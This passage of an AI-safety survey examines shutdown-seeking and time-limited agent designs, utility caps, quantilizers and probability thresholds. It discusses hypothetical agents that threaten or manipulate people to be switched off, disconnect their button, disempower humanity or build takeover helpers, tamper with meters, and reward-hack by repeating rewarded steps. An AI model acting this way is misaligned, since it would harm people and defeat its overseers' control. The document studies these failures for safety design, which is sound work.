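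| Rewards (safe, risky) | Value of always acting safely | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

The agent plays safe in the first case and takes the risk in the second, because death is still worth 0 while every other outcome is now worth less. A designer could use this to set a time limit by making rewards positive before T and negative afterwards.

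But the shortfall may not represent death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that it usually matches a real chance of dying, and suggests treating it as total ignorance about what comes next. An agent can handle this ignorance by assuming the worst. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst is 0 forever, which is the same as death. If they range from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, so the agent most avoids the action that Martin's agent would most prefer. A designer who wants an agent to seek shutdown should therefore specify the value of being off, rather than rely on the sign of the rewards.

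In the model, an agent also learns about death from one-sided evidence. Suppose it starts with equal credence in a safe world and in one that has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. If it survives 20 steps, its credence in the dangerous world falls to about 11 per cent, even if it is in that world. Only its own death would be evidence for the dangerous world, and it can never observe that. An agent that seeks shutdown has the same problem with its off switch, because it can observe presses that fail but never one that works.

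Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent with negative rewards could act as a tripwire, destroying itself once it became competent enough instead of improving itself further. They warn that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

### Shutdown as the only final goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment", because people don't share the agent's goal but can make shutdown depend on the agent doing work they value. They claim three safety benefits for this approach.

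Shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below some threshold, and could train an agent to pursue it by giving a large reward each time the agent pressed a shutdown button. The same goal would suit both an agent that checks accounts and one that writes software.

Training could still produce a slightly different goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that the agent might come to value the button itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could press it without shutting down. The agent might also learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down.

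*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes another way training can fail. When developers infer rewards from people's choices, they often end up rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because people choose those steps too. An agent that earns rewards for steps towards shutdown may stay on to repeat them. For example, if opening the shutdown menu earned 1 point and shutting down earned 10, the agent would score more by opening and closing the menu 11 times than by shutting down. The paper cites an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from rewards of this kind. It stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely, because it could keep collecting the reward for being there, while finishing the level would have ended the game.

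The second benefit is that shutdown limits what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment, in which an agent that has reached its goal keeps using resources to make success more certain. They think an agent whose goal has a deadline may be less prone to this, unless it is unsure of the time. An agent that has shut down can't take further precautions, so any entrenchment must come before it first succeeds in shutting down.

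Their third benefit is a tripwire like the one Martin and colleagues suggested. The designers put the switch behind barriers that the agent could overcome only with an ability they would consider dangerous. If the agent develops that ability, it uses it to reach the switch, and its shutdown warns people that the ability exists. The tripwire doesn't help with an agent that has some other goal and hides it during tests, or with one whose goal later changes. The agent may also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

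### Manipulation and threats

Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent seeking shutdown would manipulate people into pressing the button. In a draft posted online, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would merely lead to a shutdown, after which people could start again with another agent. A commenter found this too optimistic, because if a job is hard, the easiest way for the agent to get switched off may be to do something terrible, and it would have no clear reason to stop at threats. Another commenter suggested that people commit to shutting the agent down at the first plausible threat. The first commenter answered that the prospect of shutdown deters most agents from making threats, but this agent would welcome it.

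In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson take the objection more seriously and say that the designers have to make misbehaviour a worse route to shutdown than doing the job. They suggest a "slow shutdown", in which people reduce the agent's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer do anything to speed up its shutdown. An agent that expected this response to a threat would have a reason to do its job instead. They add that each failure ends with the agent off, so its designers can learn from what it did and try again.

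This is a good answer if the accounting agent fills its reports with insults to get itself switched off. It is much weaker if the first misbehaviour does irreversible harm. It also relies on people keeping the agent almost off, even though switching it off completely seems the obvious response to an emergency.

Manipulation could also make the agents less useful, since people would often end up switching them off. Goldstein and Robinson call this loss a safety tax, and worry that some firms would avoid it by building more dangerous agents. They suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test the development process and then deploying agents with other goals, but the deployed agents would have no tripwire. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that understanding why and how much agents resist shutdown would help people judge whether such a tax is worth accepting.

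### A primary goal and a secondary one

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives the agent the primary goal of shutting down, so that it does its job only if it fails to shut down. He compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The agent works behind a weak barrier, with the off switch just beyond it and a much stronger barrier beyond the switch. The designers try to ensure that any worrying ability gives the agent a quick way through the weak barrier. The agent should then reach the switch long before it could do anything dangerous outside.

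A designer who builds an expected-utility maximiser has to turn this ranking into numbers. If shutdown has absolute priority, the accounting agent will spend all its time pursuing even a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the switch, and will do no accounting. If shutdown is worth a fixed 1,000 points, the score for errors needs a limit well below that, for the same reason as with Tyler's reward for being off.

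Suppose the agent can earn at most 10 points for finding errors and finds one every six minutes. It then tries to reach the switch only while each minute of trying has more than about a one in 6,000 chance of success. This fits Conitzer's expectation that designers can make it optimal for the agent to give up soon and do its job.

He also sets out four conditions under which developers would never build a dangerous AI:

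- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to reach the switch.
- Developers finish testing an AI between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That AI immediately reaches the switch and presses it.
- Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof is by contradiction. If developers had built a dangerous AI, they would first have tested a weaker one that could reach the switch. The weaker AI would have shut itself down, and the developers would have stopped there, so they could not have built the dangerous one.

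Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and uses them to show what could go wrong. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or an AI's abilities may jump past the level at which it should have given a warning. Its earlier training might have taught it to complete every task it is given, so that it finishes the job before shutting down. And when an AI does shut itself down, its developers may strengthen the barrier and turn it back on.

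He adds that if a very capable AI worked for years without reaching the switch, people might come to depend on it, and its eventual shutdown could do great harm. He therefore prefers barriers that an AI either gets through at once or never gets through.

### Doubts about being off

Suppose being off is worth 1,000 points and the accounting agent can now reach its off switch. It thinks the switch has a one-in-a-million chance of not working, and a minute's inspection would halve that chance, which is worth 0.0005 points. If there is no penalty for delay, the agent inspects the switch, and then has the same reason to inspect it again. A penalty of 0.01 points per minute would outweigh the value of inspecting, so the agent would press the switch immediately.

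A small penalty is enough because this agent can't get more than 1,000 points under any strange hypothesis. That limit disappears if the agent has learned in training to shut down as many times as possible.

The agent can also correct most mistakes about the switch. Shulman's machine hesitates because it can't undo a premature shutdown, but an agent whose switch fails is still running and can try again. It has more reason to prepare if one failure might prevent further attempts. Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that tries to disempower humanity first, so that nobody can interfere. They think an ordinary shutdown attempt would be more reliable, since people might block such an agent from shutting down, and could also end the threat by letting it shut down at once.

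They add that an agent can't be wrong about having shut down. A person can falsely believe that they have made a thousand paperclips, but Descartes argued that anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. If being off means no longer existing, no agent can falsely believe that it is off. This argument fails if shutdown is defined as computing use below a threshold, as they also suggest, because a slowed agent could still be thinking and could be wrong about how much computing it is using. The agent also can't tell by thinking whether a copy of it is running elsewhere, or whether someone will restart it later.

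A restart matters most to an agent that seeks permanent shutdown. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft argues that even a small chance of being restarted gives such an agent a reason to disempower humanity before it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson worry more about an agent that seeks temporary shutdown, which might set up defences for the time it is off, especially if it has a second goal to return to. Another commenter adds that such an agent might switch itself off and on forever.

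A shutdown-seeking agent might leave a helper behind to prevent a restart. Conitzer worries that an AI might launch several powerful systems before shutting down, to make sure it had succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson expect such an agent to build helpers that also seek shutdown, because it would fear an unsafe helper much as people fear an unsafe AI. But an agent about to shut down has little reason for this fear, since a helper's later misbehaviour would matter to the agent only if it caused a restart.

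The agent may also have a reason to help other AIs shut down. Conitzer notes that under some decision theories, its choice to help them is evidence that similar AIs will help it. He suggests asking each AI to shut down without help from other AIs, which might remove this reason.

Conitzer also asks what the agent should do if it is in a simulation, but leaves the question open. If the goal is to be off within the simulation, pressing the switch in front of the agent is enough. If the agent must also be off outside the simulation, it needs to influence whoever runs it, perhaps by misbehaving until they delete the agent. With a one-in-a-million credence that it is in a simulation, trying this is worth at most a thousandth of a point, so the penalty for delay would still make the agent press the switch at once. An agent with strong evidence of a simulation would be harder to deter from trying.

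Doubts about copies could lead to the most destructive behaviour. Goldstein and Robinson describe an agent that counts every copy or similar version of itself as part of itself, and so might try to destroy the world to make sure none was left. This is a more dangerous form of Tyler's problem of defining "off", because shutdown is now the agent's main goal.

To avoid these dangers, Conitzer proposes asking for a quick and graceful shutdown. A quick shutdown leaves no time for endless checks or elaborate helpers, and a graceful one changes little else in the world. The agent needs both requirements because it may otherwise shut down quickly by causing an explosion, or take a century to plan a graceful exit. A very high penalty for delay could also lead the accounting agent to leave its ten rented servers running, unless the designer counts this as ungraceful.

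Conitzer accepts that "graceful" is hard to define precisely, and suggests borrowing from work on low-impact agents, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's. He would also make the switch simple, fast and reliable, and much easier to reach than any other way of shutting down. This approach relies less on the definition, because an agent with such a switch has little to gain from shutting down any other way.

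### Pressing the button or being off

The designer still has to choose exactly what the agent should achieve. If the agent's goal is to press the button, it can disconnect the button, press it and keep running. It may then doubt that it pressed the button, and Conitzer warns that it might gather resources to make sure, or press again and again.

If an agent's goal is to be off, it has no reason to disconnect its shutdown button, and it stops checking whether it has succeeded once it is off. But any method of shutting down would satisfy the goal, including blowing up the world.

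Conitzer therefore suggests combining the two, so that the agent's goal is to shut itself down by pressing the button. Neither a disconnected button nor an explosion would satisfy this goal. The agent could still take over the building to protect the button before pressing it, so the shutdown must also be quick and graceful.

This wording causes a problem if the button breaks. An agent that only has to be off would look for another way to shut down, but one that has to use the button must repair it or turn to its secondary goal. For the accounting agent, turning to the secondary goal means going back to the ledgers after the deadline, so the firm would still need a way to cut the power from outside.

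## Capping utility and ignoring small probabilities

Tyler's reward for being off, Thornley's neutral agent and Conitzer's secondary goal each need a limit on how much the agent could gain. A designer might hope that this limit is enough by itself. The stopping inequality multiplies a huge gain by a tiny probability, so the designer can either cap the gain or change how the agent treats the probability.

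### What a cap achieves

A bounded utility function stays between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Suppose the accounting agent loses 1 point by running late and can gain at most 100 points under any hypothesis. The threshold is then 1/(100 + 1), or about 1 per cent, so the agent stops unless it seriously doubts its clock or its records. A simulation whose owners promise 3↑↑↑↑3 corrected errors counts for no more than 100 points.

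The cap also prevents small doubts from adding up to a large one. The thousand one-in-a-billion hypotheses that together outweighed the penalty for lateness now contribute at most a ten-thousandth of a point in total. The cap also ensures that expected utilities always exist, so de Blanc's theorems don't apply.

The designer has to choose the maximum carefully. An agent whose total is capped at 8 has no reason to look for the last two errors in ledgers that contain ten, but a cap of a billion gives almost no protection.

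The minimum can also remove the agent's reason to shut down. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every minute it runs late, and its utility can't fall below −100. If it found 10 errors and then a process failed to close, it would reach the minimum after 110 minutes. From then on it would lose nothing by staying on, and any doubt would be enough to keep it running. The designer could instead halve the penalty for each successive late minute, so that the total never exceeds 2 points. The agent would then always lose something by staying on, but after 20 minutes the penalty for the next minute would be only about a millionth of a point, and the threshold would have fallen to about one in 100 million.

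### Endless checking

A cap limits G, but the threshold depends just as much on L, which may be close to zero for an agent that has met its goal. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Suppose it scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, a very tight cap. After counting the paperclips, it has a credence of 0.999999 that it has succeeded, so switching off has an expected score of 0.999999. If a recount would let it find and fix half the possible mistakes, recounting has an expected score of 0.9999995. The AI loses nothing by staying on, so it recounts, and then has the same reason to recount again. Bostrom points out that the AI can never rule out false memories or a hallucination, so it would probably keep building infrastructure rather than halt.

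In 2011, participants in the online thread *The Friendly AI Game* proposed utility functions for a very capable AI and looked for ways each could go wrong. One participant suggested a capped and easy goal, in which the AI would deposit 100 dollars in a bank account and shut down once its utility reached the maximum. A reply that credits Shulman describes a case where ordinary methods give the AI a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The AI could add 0.099 percentage points by drastic means, such as starting a nuclear war to distract anything that might interfere. It would lose nothing if the war destroyed the bank five minutes after the deposit. The proposer answered that hacking several banks would work better than a war. That may be true, but it protects people only as long as war is a less effective way to secure the deposit.

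Another participant explained that after the deposit, unless the AI has an explicit goal of shutting down, its utility can rise further only in "skeptical scenarios" where it hasn't really reached the maximum. It therefore devotes all its resources to making sure that no demon is deceiving it, and perhaps that no time traveller can undo its success. The proposer suggested giving infinite utility to being off once the money was in the account. But this abandons the cap, and the AI would then accept any finite harm to make its shutdown slightly more likely. Someone else imagined the AI stopping just short of the maximum, building a second AI that would take over the universe as a precaution to protect the money, then finishing the job and switching off.

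A deadline removes some of these incentives. If the goal is to have the money in the account at noon, an agent that finds a failure at one o'clock can't fix it, so it gains nothing by checking unless its clock is wrong or it can change the past. If the goal is to deposit the money as soon as possible, the agent still has a reason to check, because it could correct any mistake it found. An agent that has to make a million paperclips every year has a reason not to turn the Earth into a counting machine, since doing so might provoke people to stop it before it can make next year's paperclips.

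*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes the same weakness of capped utility in ethics. In its example, historians in a utopia can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. If value has an upper limit and the past was good, the world is already close to that limit, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. An action that helps only a few people, and only if the records were falsified, can then count for more.

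The accounting agent could make this choice during its hour. Suppose each correction adds less to the agent's score as it approaches a maximum of 10, and correcting the next real error would add 0.01 points. If there is a one-in-200 chance that the agent's records are false and it still has all 10 points to earn, investigating them is worth up to 0.05 points. The agent would investigate its records and leave the real error in the books.

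### A small cost for running

One proposal from 2009 tried to make an AI retire as soon as it reached its maximum:

U(n) = max(U(n − 1), −x²)

Here n counts the ticks of a clock and x is a number that the AI's keepers send it. If they send 3 and then 1, the AI's utility rises from −9 to −1, and it stays at −1 if they then send 5. Utility can never rise above 0, and it can never fall, so the AI has no need to protect what it has achieved. An AI that seized control of the input would set x to 0, and the proposer hoped it would then stop acting permanently.

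But because utility can't fall, L is zero once the AI has succeeded, so the slightest doubt that x was really 0 gives it a reason to keep running. A commenter asked what x refers to, which matters because an AI can be surer about a number in its own memory than about a message from its keepers, although it could still misread its memory. The proposer also suggested skipping more processor cycles as utility approached the maximum, so that the AI would slow almost to a halt once it succeeded, but accepted that a superintelligence could avoid this.

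A more direct solution is to penalize the agent for running. Ignoring the deadline, suppose the accounting agent has earned its maximum of 10 points but sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that its records are wrong. Each check takes a minute, halves that chance and lets the agent repair any mistake it finds. The first check raises its expected score by 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 points, and each later check adds half as much as the one before.

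| Check | Value of the check | Value after a running cost of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Second | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| Third | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| Fourth | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

The agent stops after three checks. Even if the penalty were a thousand times smaller, it would make only ten more. The penalty hardly affects the agent's ordinary work, because a minute of looking for errors earns about 0.17 points.

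The running cost replaces L in the stopping inequality. With a cap of 10 and a cost of 0.001, the agent carries on if its credence that another minute would earn it the full 10 points is above about one in 10,000. The designer could raise this threshold to about one in 61 by raising the cost almost to the value of a minute's work, but if the cost exceeded that value, the agent would do no accounting.

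The designer also has to decide what the penalty for running measures. If it measures the agent's own processor time, the agent can avoid it by renting a server to do its checking. If it depends on the reading of an electricity meter, the agent can gain by altering the meter. The penalty therefore has to depend on the electricity that the agent and its helpers actually use, and the agent can have doubts about that as well. These doubts matter less than doubts about the clock, since the agent loses only 0.06 points for each hour it runs and can't regain more than it has lost.

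### Settling for a good enough action

Another way to limit the influence of huge gains is to stop the agent from searching for the best action. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. Suppose that level is 10 points. At T, switching off is worth 10 points, while carrying on is worth 1,009 because it has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding a billion. Both actions reach the level, so the satisficer may choose either. It may also accept a plan to build a maximiser, since that would reach the level too.

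*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further by exploring agents that aim at a target without using a utility function. An agent that aimed for an expected score of exactly 10 would reject an option with an expected score of 1,009. But if it expected to find only 8 errors, it could make up the missing 2 points with a one-in-a-million chance of 2 million, so even a modest target can give an agent a reason to pursue improbable physics.

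Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design called a quantilizer. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the design with the example of a maximiser that trades on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under a process the designer trusts, such as the habits of human bookkeepers. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random.

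*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition. Let M be the smallest score for which the actions scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q. An action above M has its base probability divided by q, and actions that score exactly M share whatever probability remains. A quantilizer therefore never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted process does. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, and c(a) is any harm it does that the utility function leaves out, then

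expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

For example, if a bookkeeper does an average of one dollar's worth of unnoticed damage an hour, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most 100 dollars' worth an hour on average. The designer doesn't need to know what form the damage takes. *When to use quantilization* notes that this is the best guarantee available when the designer knows only that the missing effects are harmful. It adds that no guarantee is possible if the people who write the goal leave out mistakes that they themselves often make.

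*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, but a hard search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, which is a serious difficulty for a machine that has to do things no person has done.

A quantilizer is better at avoiding drastic actions than at stopping. Suppose that when the hour is up, 90 per cent of bookkeepers switch off the computer and 10 per cent keep reading, including the one bookkeeper in a million who tries to take over other computers. Suppose also that the agent's improbable hypotheses make carrying on score higher than switching off. With q = 0.1, the agent chooses only among the ways of carrying on, so it never stops, and at each decision it has a one-in-100,000 chance of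 trying to take over other computers. With q = 0.5, it switches off 80 per cent of the time. If it decides again every minute, the chance that it is still running after five decisions is about one in 3,000. A designer who wants it to stop at once needs either examples in which almost everyone stops or a q close to 1, but a q that high makes the agent little better than the people it copies.

This loss of performance is the usual objection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects agents that optimise less strongly to do significantly worse, because the restriction affects all their planning, and doubts that the method is cost-effective. The research group Forethought has also called training a quantilizer an open problem. It favours risk-averse AIs, for which each further gain adds less utility than the last. Such AIs still maximise expected utility, so they fit the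 standard model, but their utility doesn't necessarily have an upper limit. If utility were the square root of the number of errors found, 10²⁰ errors would still be worth 10 billion points, and a one-in-a-million chance of finding them would be worth 10,000.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A designer can instead make the agent treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has named it Nicolausian discounting. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the accounting agent would ignore its one-in-a-million doubt about physics and switch off to avoid the penalty for lateness.

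When an agent ignores small probabilities, its conclusions depend on how it divides up the possibilities. Suppose an abrupt shutdown has a one-in-1,000 chance of corrupting one page of the ledgers, and each of a thousand pages is equally likely to be affected. The chance for each page is then one in a million. An agent that considers the pages separately ignores them all and concludes that there is no risk. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the agent describes outcomes in enough detail, every outcome falls below the threshold, including the ordinary ones.

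Dividing a risk over time has the same effect. Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* describes an agent that disregards small probabilities. A commenter on it imagines a self-driving car that ignores risks below one in 10,000. The car accepts a crash risk just under that level each time it overtakes, so after 10,000 attempts it has about a 63 per cent chance of having crashed.

Nicholas Smith's version requires the threshold to be no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome. This ensures that the agent never ignores every outcome, but it doesn't save the ledgers. The most likely outcome is that the shutdown does no damage, so the agent can still ignore the chance that it does.

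Beckstead and Thomas construct a better rule, which they call tail discounting. The agent orders the possible outcomes of an action from worst to best and sets aside both ends, each with a total probability of, say, one in 100,000. It compares actions by the expected value of the remaining outcomes and uses the ones it set aside only to break ties. The thousand damaged pages now count as one group of bad outcomes with a probability of one in 1,000, so the agent no longer ignores them.

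The tie-break can affect whether a time-limited agent stops. If lateness carries a penalty, the agent ignores its one-in-a-million chance of a billion points and stops. But under a hard cut-off, stopping and carrying on are otherwise worth the same, so the agent uses the extreme outcomes to break the tie and carries on. If the rule gave those outcomes no weight at all, the agent would be indifferent between stopping and carrying on.

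Tail discounting also makes the agent sensitive to tiny changes near the threshold. The agent ignores the billion-point gain when its credence in it is 0.9 in 100,000. If one odd clock reading raises that credence to 1.1 in 100,000, the part above the threshold is worth about 1,000 points and the agent carries on. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold could exclude all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

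In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes basing the threshold on the agent's own reliability. The agent estimates the probability that its reasoning or perception has failed completely, perhaps one in 10 billion, and ignores any hypothesis less likely than that. Razdan argues that no evidence could make such a hypothesis believable, because a failure would always explain the evidence better. This claim is too strong, because any particular sequence of 40 coin flips has a probability of about one in a trillion, yet someone who watches the flips can reasonably believe what they saw.

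Razdan's rule also does little for a time-limited agent. Hallucinations, hardware faults and deception are the failures that set the rule's threshold, so an agent following it wouldn't ignore them. They are also the agent's main reasons to doubt that the hour is over. Razdan recommends a cap on utility as well, and a time-limited agent would need that protection.

The online essay *The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle* argues that agents don't need a threshold. On this view, the least likely worlds are chaotic, so their rewards are random and average out to zero. But this describes only worlds about as complex as everything the agent has observed, which may be millions of bits of data. A world in which the threat of Yudkowsky's mugger is true can be far simpler, so it isn't one of the chaotic ones.

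### Thresholds and helpers

Armstrong's agent applies its threshold to its whole future at once. It considers complete policies, each of which specifies what it would do in every situation. For each policy, it finds a ceiling that its utility has a probability of at most ε of exceeding, and a floor that its utility has a probability of at most ε of falling below. It treats any utility above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling and any utility below the floor as equal to the floor, then chooses the policy with the highest resulting expected utility.

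Suppose ε is one in 100,000 and the accounting agent has found 10 errors. If it carries on, it almost certainly ends with 9 points, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of a billion. The ceiling for carrying on is 9, so carrying on is worth 9. Stopping is worth 10, so the agent stops. Unlike a fixed cap, the ceiling depends on the probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how many errors are enough.

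A commenter objected that this agent also turns down good bets. If ε is one in 1,000, it won't give up 1 point for a one-in-2,000 chance of 4,000 points, although the bet is worth 2 points on average. The commenter argued that refusing the bet amounts to valuing the prize at less than 4,000, so the designer should write a lower number into the utility function. Armstrong replied that any fixed limit would be arbitrary, and that people's values are much less certain for extreme cases than for everyday ones.

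He then asked what threshold the agent would give to helpers that judge each decision separately. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000, and a helper will have two chances to buy a ticket, at a negligible price, that pays 1 point with a probability of 0.75 in 1,000. Buying both tickets gives about a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of winning at least once. This is above the main agent's threshold, so it wants the helper to buy both. A helper with the same threshold would refuse each ticket, so the agent gives the helper a lower threshold.

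In another world, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will offer the helper a ticket that pays with a probability of 1.5 in 1,000. At the start, the chance that the ticket will be on offer and pay is 0.75 in 1,000, so the main agent doesn't want the helper to buy it. A helper with the same threshold as the agent would buy the ticket if offered it, so the agent gives the helper a higher threshold. Armstrong concludes that the helper's threshold may be lower than the agent's, higher or the same, depending on the world.

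A designer therefore can't assume that helpers will share the caution of the agent that builds them. Suppose the accounting agent has a threshold of one in 100,000 and knows of ten unrelated ways physics might allow a billion-point gain, each with a credence of 0.4 in 100,000. It would ignore any one of them. But the probability that at least one works is about 4 in 100,000, so the agent has a reason to set its ten rented servers to work on all of them.

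One commenter suggested that the agent could escape its threshold completely by building an insurance company that bought every improbable prize from its helpers at a fair price, so that each helper received a guaranteed payment for pursuing tiny chances. Pooling the prizes would work for many unrelated chances, but it wouldn't help with a single hypothesis about physics, because either all the prizes that depended on it would appear or none would.

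### Doubting hypotheses that offer great influence

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers changing the agent's credences instead of its decision rule. He examines a leverage penalty, which lowers the credence of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect if it were true. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a justification. If a vast number of people exist, very few can each be solely responsible for the fate of all the rest, so a randomly chosen person is very unlikely to be in that position. Yudkowsky adds that the same reasoning can apply to causes and effects in general, so it could cover errors in a ledger.

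With the penalty, the expected gain no longer depends on the size of the possible gain. Suppose the accounting agent would give a strange hypothesis a credence of one in a million if the hypothesis implied that it could influence a single error. If the hypothesis implies that it can influence G errors, the penalty divides the credence by G, and the expected gain is (1/1,000,000 × 1/G) × G, or a millionth of a point for any G. Deducting 1 point for lateness is then enough to make the agent stop. Under a hard cut-off, even a millionth of a point would keep it running.

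The expected gain still rises to about 1,000 points if the agent observes something a billion times more likely under the strange hypothesis than under ordinary physics. Yudkowsky finds it odd that an agent should respond to the strength of the evidence and not to the number of lives at stake, but he couldn't find a better candidate than this penalty combined with one for complexity.

The main drawback is that the agent may refuse to believe obviously true things. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and proves his powers by opening a fiery portal in the sky. The listener accepts that the portal is there but still gives the offer a credence of about one in a googolplex. Overcoming that would take about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than a human brain could receive. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy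 perfectly, and the listener rejects them because they imply that people alive today could affect a googolplex of descendants.

Smaller numbers don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky estimates that the whole reachable universe might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the penalty assigns a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ to humans on Earth being responsible for it. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that improbability, and human eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second.

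A firm would hardly mind if its accounting agent were wrong about dark energy, but the penalty would be a serious defect in an agent that did physics. The penalty also raises a worry close to Omohundro's, because a hypothesis's importance now affects whether the agent believes it. Hanson's argument partly answers this worry, since it relies on how many people could have such influence, not on what the agent would like to be true.

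### The debate over fanaticism

These repairs make an agent reject gambles that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would take, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain is better than any certain moderate gain. Beckstead and Thomas introduce the problem with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent. The person dies that night after making 50,000 swaps, which left less than one chance in 10²¹ of living a vast number of years.

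Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to accept one of three unwelcome results:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability in return for any increase in the prize, however large.
- A non-transitive theory can prefer each ticket to the one before it without preferring the last to the first.

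Capping a maximiser's utility makes it timid instead of reckless. Giving it non-transitive preferences could make it waste resources, like Omohundro's driver, who keeps circling between three cities.

Timidity can require extreme caution even when no tiny probabilities are involved. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years bring a person very close to the maximum utility. The person would then refuse a coin toss that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads if tails gives 10¹⁰ happy years and one extra second of misery. Beckstead and Thomas also object that a cap makes the value of an action depend on distant events. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies, helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly matter. The accounting agent's designer can avoid this dependence by counting only errors in the firm's own ledgers.

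*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that separability, the general principle behind the objection about distant events, leads to a contradiction. Separability says that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. The proof uses a gamble W that pays 2 points if a coin first lands heads on toss 1, 4 if on toss 2, 8 if on toss 3, and so on. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities but pay 1 point less, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W are better than X and Y together.

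Russell then uses one extra coin to link X and Y. If it lands heads, X gives 1 point and Y gives twice the result of W, minus 1. If it lands tails, they swap. Each still has the right probabilities, but their sum is always twice the result of W. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than a sum that always gives the same total as they do. Either separability is false or the total is not all that matters. Beckstead and Thomas had allowed that modest exceptions to separability might be acceptable, but Russell thinks that the failure of the general principle should weaken people's confidence in the particular cases too.

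The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson gives another argument for fanaticism. If fanaticism is false, some risky option is not better than a safe one. But adding the right kind of uncertainty about an unrelated matter, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, can make the risky option at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some. The risky option then seems better. Yet if historians resolved the uncertainty, it would again be no better than the safe one, whatever they found. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

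Russell replies that fanatics break the same rule, which is that if an option would not be better no matter what one learned, it is not better now. A fanatic can construct a gamble that they rank above every one of its possible prizes. Given two separate gambles of this kind, the fanatic prefers the one with slightly larger prizes. But whichever prize that gamble wins, once the fanatic learns the result, they would prefer the other gamble, whose outcome is still unknown.

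Russell doesn't claim to have refuted fanaticism, because weaker versions of the same principles support it, and he finds every consistent view strange. But his results give a designer some reason to prefer a cap to a threshold. Maximising a capped utility function is consistent with the rule about learning, while ignoring small probabilities violates even a weak version of it. An agent with a threshold can treat two options as equal when one is better in some very unlikely event, then prefer that one once the event happens. It can also be better off without information. Under Christian Tarsney's more permissive theory, neither the fanatical gamble nor the safe option ranks above the other, so an agent that followed it might or might not stop on time.

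The harm from capping a machine's utility depends on the machine's job. The firm loses nothing if its accounting agent turns down a remote chance of correcting 10⁸⁰ errors. But if a machine protects people from disasters, capping how bad it can rate an outcome means that a million more deaths in a large enough disaster would barely change what it does.

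## Restricting the goal to the physics we know

Capping utility or setting a threshold for small probabilities changes how an agent treats ordinary gambles as well as strange ones. A designer worried only about improbable physics can use a narrower fix, which generalises Omohundro's rule about other worlds. The agent keeps all its beliefs, but its goal applies only to worlds where physics works as it appears to.

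### Multiplying by one or zero

Let A be the condition that apparent physics holds, and let 1_A be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. The designer replaces the utility function u with

U = u × 1_A

The expected utility of an action a is then

P(A given a) × (expected u given A and a)

If no action can change the probability of A, that probability scales every action's score equally, so it can't affect which action scores highest. The agent compares stopping with carrying on only in the worlds where A is true.

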